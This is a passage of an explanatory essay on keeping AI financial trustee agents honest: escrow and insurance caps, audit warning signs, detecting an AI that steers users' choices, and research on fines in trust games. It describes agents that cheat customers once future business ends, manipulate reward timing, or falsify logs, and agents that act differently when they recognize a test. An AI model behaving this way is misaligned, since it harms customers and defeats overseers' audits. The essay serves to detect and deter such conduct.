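A customer can withdraw the money first and then tell the agent they are leaving. That works only if the agent has no earlier evidence of the plan, and an agent with access to the customer's email often does. It is safer for the bank to end the agent's access as soon as the customer asks to close the account, without requiring the agent's cooperation. The operator can also keep information about customers' plans to leave away from the part of the system that moves money.

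Escrow, in which an independent third party holds money until both sides have met their obligations, gives the operator something to lose even at the end. If the third party holds D units of the operator's fees and gives them to the customer in case of theft, the cap becomes

B ≤ D + pm/(1 − p)

The table uses m = 40 and holds back three periods' fees, so D = 120.

| Chance that the customer stays (p) | Cap without escrow | Cap with 120 in escrow |
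| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 760 | 880 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 480 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 213 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 147 |
| 0 (announced last period) | 0 | 120 |

The last row matters most because, without escrow, no amount is safe in an announced last period. To protect 300 units until the final day, the third party would have to hold 300 units of the operator's money, equal to the fees from seven and a half periods. A new operator may not be able to afford this. Someone also has to decide disputes, since a dishonest customer could claim a theft that never happened.

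Insurance, by contrast, repays the customer but leaves the operator's gain from theft unchanged, so on its own it doesn't raise the cap. It may even lower the cap, because customers who know they will be repaid have less reason to check. Insurance deters theft only if the insurer tries to recover the money from the operator. If the insurer recovers half of what operators take, an operator that takes B keeps only B/2 on average, and the cap doubles from 360 to 720. Insurance also covers honest mistakes, which no incentive can prevent, so an operator may sensibly want insurance as well as a deterrent to theft.

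### What to look for in the records

A self-interested agent that behaves well because it expects more business will treat customers differently when that expectation changes. Auditors can look for these differences in its records.

| Warning sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous early returns, then a decline | The same customers' returns in early and later months | An advertised introductory offer, or falling market rates |
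| Worse treatment of customers who can't leave | Customers with similar balances who can and can't leave | Fewer accounts or funds available to the second group |
| A change near the end of a contract | Closing and continuing accounts in the same month | Customers who need quick access to their money |

The first sign is the pattern that MAX, the trustee trained only on its own earnings, showed against people. Company-wide averages can hide it. Suppose customers send 20 units per round and an agent returns 36 of the tripled amount in rounds 1 to 3, 27 in rounds 4 to 7 and 15 in rounds 8 to 10. A customer who stays for all ten rounds loses 5 units in each of the last three. But if the company is growing quickly, 60% of its customers might be in the first stage, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The average return is then

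0.6 × 36 + 0.3 × 27 + 0.1 × 15 = 31.2

which is more than an equal split. Auditors should therefore follow the same customers over time instead of averaging over everyone in a given month.

Auditors should also compare each return with what was possible at the time. A fall from 4% to 3% doesn't mean the agent is doing worse if every bank has cut its rates by a percentage point. For a savings agent, the best measure is the shortfall, meaning the interest a customer would have earned at the best available bank minus what the customer earned.

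For the second sign, auditors could compare shortfalls between workers whose employer chose the agent and people who chose it themselves. If shortfalls typically vary by about $40 between customers, auditors need roughly 250 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a $10 difference. Most sizeable operators have that many. Auditors can make the same comparison between customers who read every statement and those who never log in.

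The third sign is harder to interpret because people who leave differ from people who stay. Auditors can solve this problem by opening matching test accounts and putting an email about closing the account in a randomly chosen half of the inboxes. If only those accounts get worse rates, the email is almost certainly the reason. Unlike tests before release, this experiment runs in the agent's real setting, where the agent is less likely to recognize the test.

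An audit depends on accurate records. For each decision, the operator should store the options the agent saw, the one it chose, how much each option would have earned for the customer and the operator, and whether the agent had information that the customer was leaving. The auditor should then check the payments against the bank's records, because an agent or operator that cheats customers might also falsify a log.

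### Detecting steering from customers' choices

Payment records can miss an agent that manipulates customers' decisions, for example by choosing when to reward them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such manipulation from people's behavior. It examines how people behaved in two simple tasks when an AI had learned to steer them. In one, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the AI steered them by deciding when a choice earned a reward. In the other, people had to either respond to a signal or hold back.

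George and colleagues fitted a neural network with only four internal units to people's choices. They then calculated where a person's preference would settle if the same event, such as choosing an option and getting no reward, kept repeating. After repeated missing rewards, the preference settled at −0.24 in log-odds without steering, which means choosing a given option about 44% of the time. With steering, it settled at 1.11, or about 75%. The AI had changed how people responded to missing rewards, but the researchers report no significant change in how people responded to the rewards they received in this task.

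In the proposed audit, the auditor fits the small network to each user's choices, calculates where the user's preference settles after missing rewards, and flags users for whom that point has drifted outside the range found in people nobody is steering.

This idea is promising but far from ready for a savings agent. George and colleagues didn't test a trust game, and a customer may make five decisions about savings in a year, compared with the hundreds of choices a person can make in a laboratory task. Customers also change their habits when they lose a job or have a child, so an auditor would need to compare them with similar customers who don't have the agent.

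People's behavior before any steering predicted how strongly the AI would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60 between their starting point and their susceptibility. An auditor could use this to protect vulnerable customers, but it could also help an operator target them. Customers should therefore know who holds profiles of their susceptibility, and the people who set the agent's objective shouldn't have access to those profiles.

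### Whether penalties make a trustee less trustworthy

Fines, the obvious response when an audit finds a violation, can backfire with people. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), students in Bonn played one round of the trust game, with each side starting with 10 units. The investor also stated how much the trustee should return. In one version, the investor could commit in advance to fining the trustee 4 units for returning less than the stated amount.

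| Condition | Share of the tripled amount returned | Investor's final payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine possible | 40.6% | 11.3 |
| Investor could threaten a fine but didn't | 47.6% | 13.8 |
| Investor threatened a fine | 30.3% | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened a fine finished with less than the 10 units they started with. But investors chose whether to make the threat, and those who did also sent less, which could itself have annoyed trustees. After adjusting for the amounts sent and demanded, Fehr and Rockenbach still found that the threat reduced returns by about 4.6 units. The effect is large, but only 15 investors in this experiment chose not to threaten.

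The effect of threatening a fine depended on how much the investor demanded. When the demand would leave the investor with no more than the trustee, the threat lowered the return from 43% to 35%, which wasn't statistically significant. When the demand would leave the investor with more than the trustee, the threat lowered the return from 60% to 22%. Trustees seem to have objected mainly to investors who used the fine to get an unfair share.

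An AI need not react this way, because its response depends on its objective. Suppose an investor in this game sends all 10 units and demands 25 back. The AI trustee then has 40 units and the investor has none. Returning 20 would split the units equally, so the demand is greedy. The fine's only effect is to remove 4 units from the trustee.

| AI trustee's objective | Return without a fine | Return with the fine |
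| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse (β above 1/2) | 20 | 18 |
| Sum of both payoffs | anything from 0 to 30 | anything from 25 to 30 |

The self-interested AI pays the fine because 4 is less than the 25 it would have to return. It has no goodwill to lose, so a larger fine can only improve its behavior, and it would return the 25 if the fine exceeded that amount. The inequity-averse AI also pays the fine and splits the remaining 36 units equally, so it returns slightly less than before only because there is less to share. The AI that maximizes the sum would have no reason to repay without the fine, but with the fine it returns at least the 25 that the investor demands, because doing so avoids destroying 4 units.

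These results change if the investor receives the fine. The inequity-averse AI returns 16 and pays the fine of 4, so both sides finish with 20, as they would have without a threat. The AI that maximizes the sum is again indifferent to how much it returns, because the fine no longer reduces the sum.

A language model might not follow its objective this closely, and it could have learned resentment from human writing, though there is some evidence against such resentment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models of several sizes with people in a public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32. Models punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, and calling the penalty a "punishment"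 instead of a "deduction" didn't make them contribute less.

So these models showed little sign of resentment, but the threat of punishment didn't improve their behavior either. A fine that is only a number in a model's instructions may have no effect unless the model's objective includes it. Fining the operator makes more sense, because the operator can change the objective or replace the model.

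That fine has to be large enough to cancel the operator's expected gain from a bad choice. If the operator gains $30 from each bad choice and auditors catch one in 20, the fine has to be at least $30/0.05 = $600. A $100 fine would cost it only $5 per choice on average, and it would treat that as a business expense. The people who run the operator might resent a harsh penalty, as the students in Bonn did. They have less reason to if the fine enforces the repayment rule their own company published, because it then holds the company only to what it promised.

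The results from Bonn apply more directly when an AI lends to people, because then the trustees are human. Such an AI should threaten a penalty only to enforce fair terms. With a borrower who has a good record, it may do better to say that it could charge a late fee but has chosen not to, because trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine and didn't.
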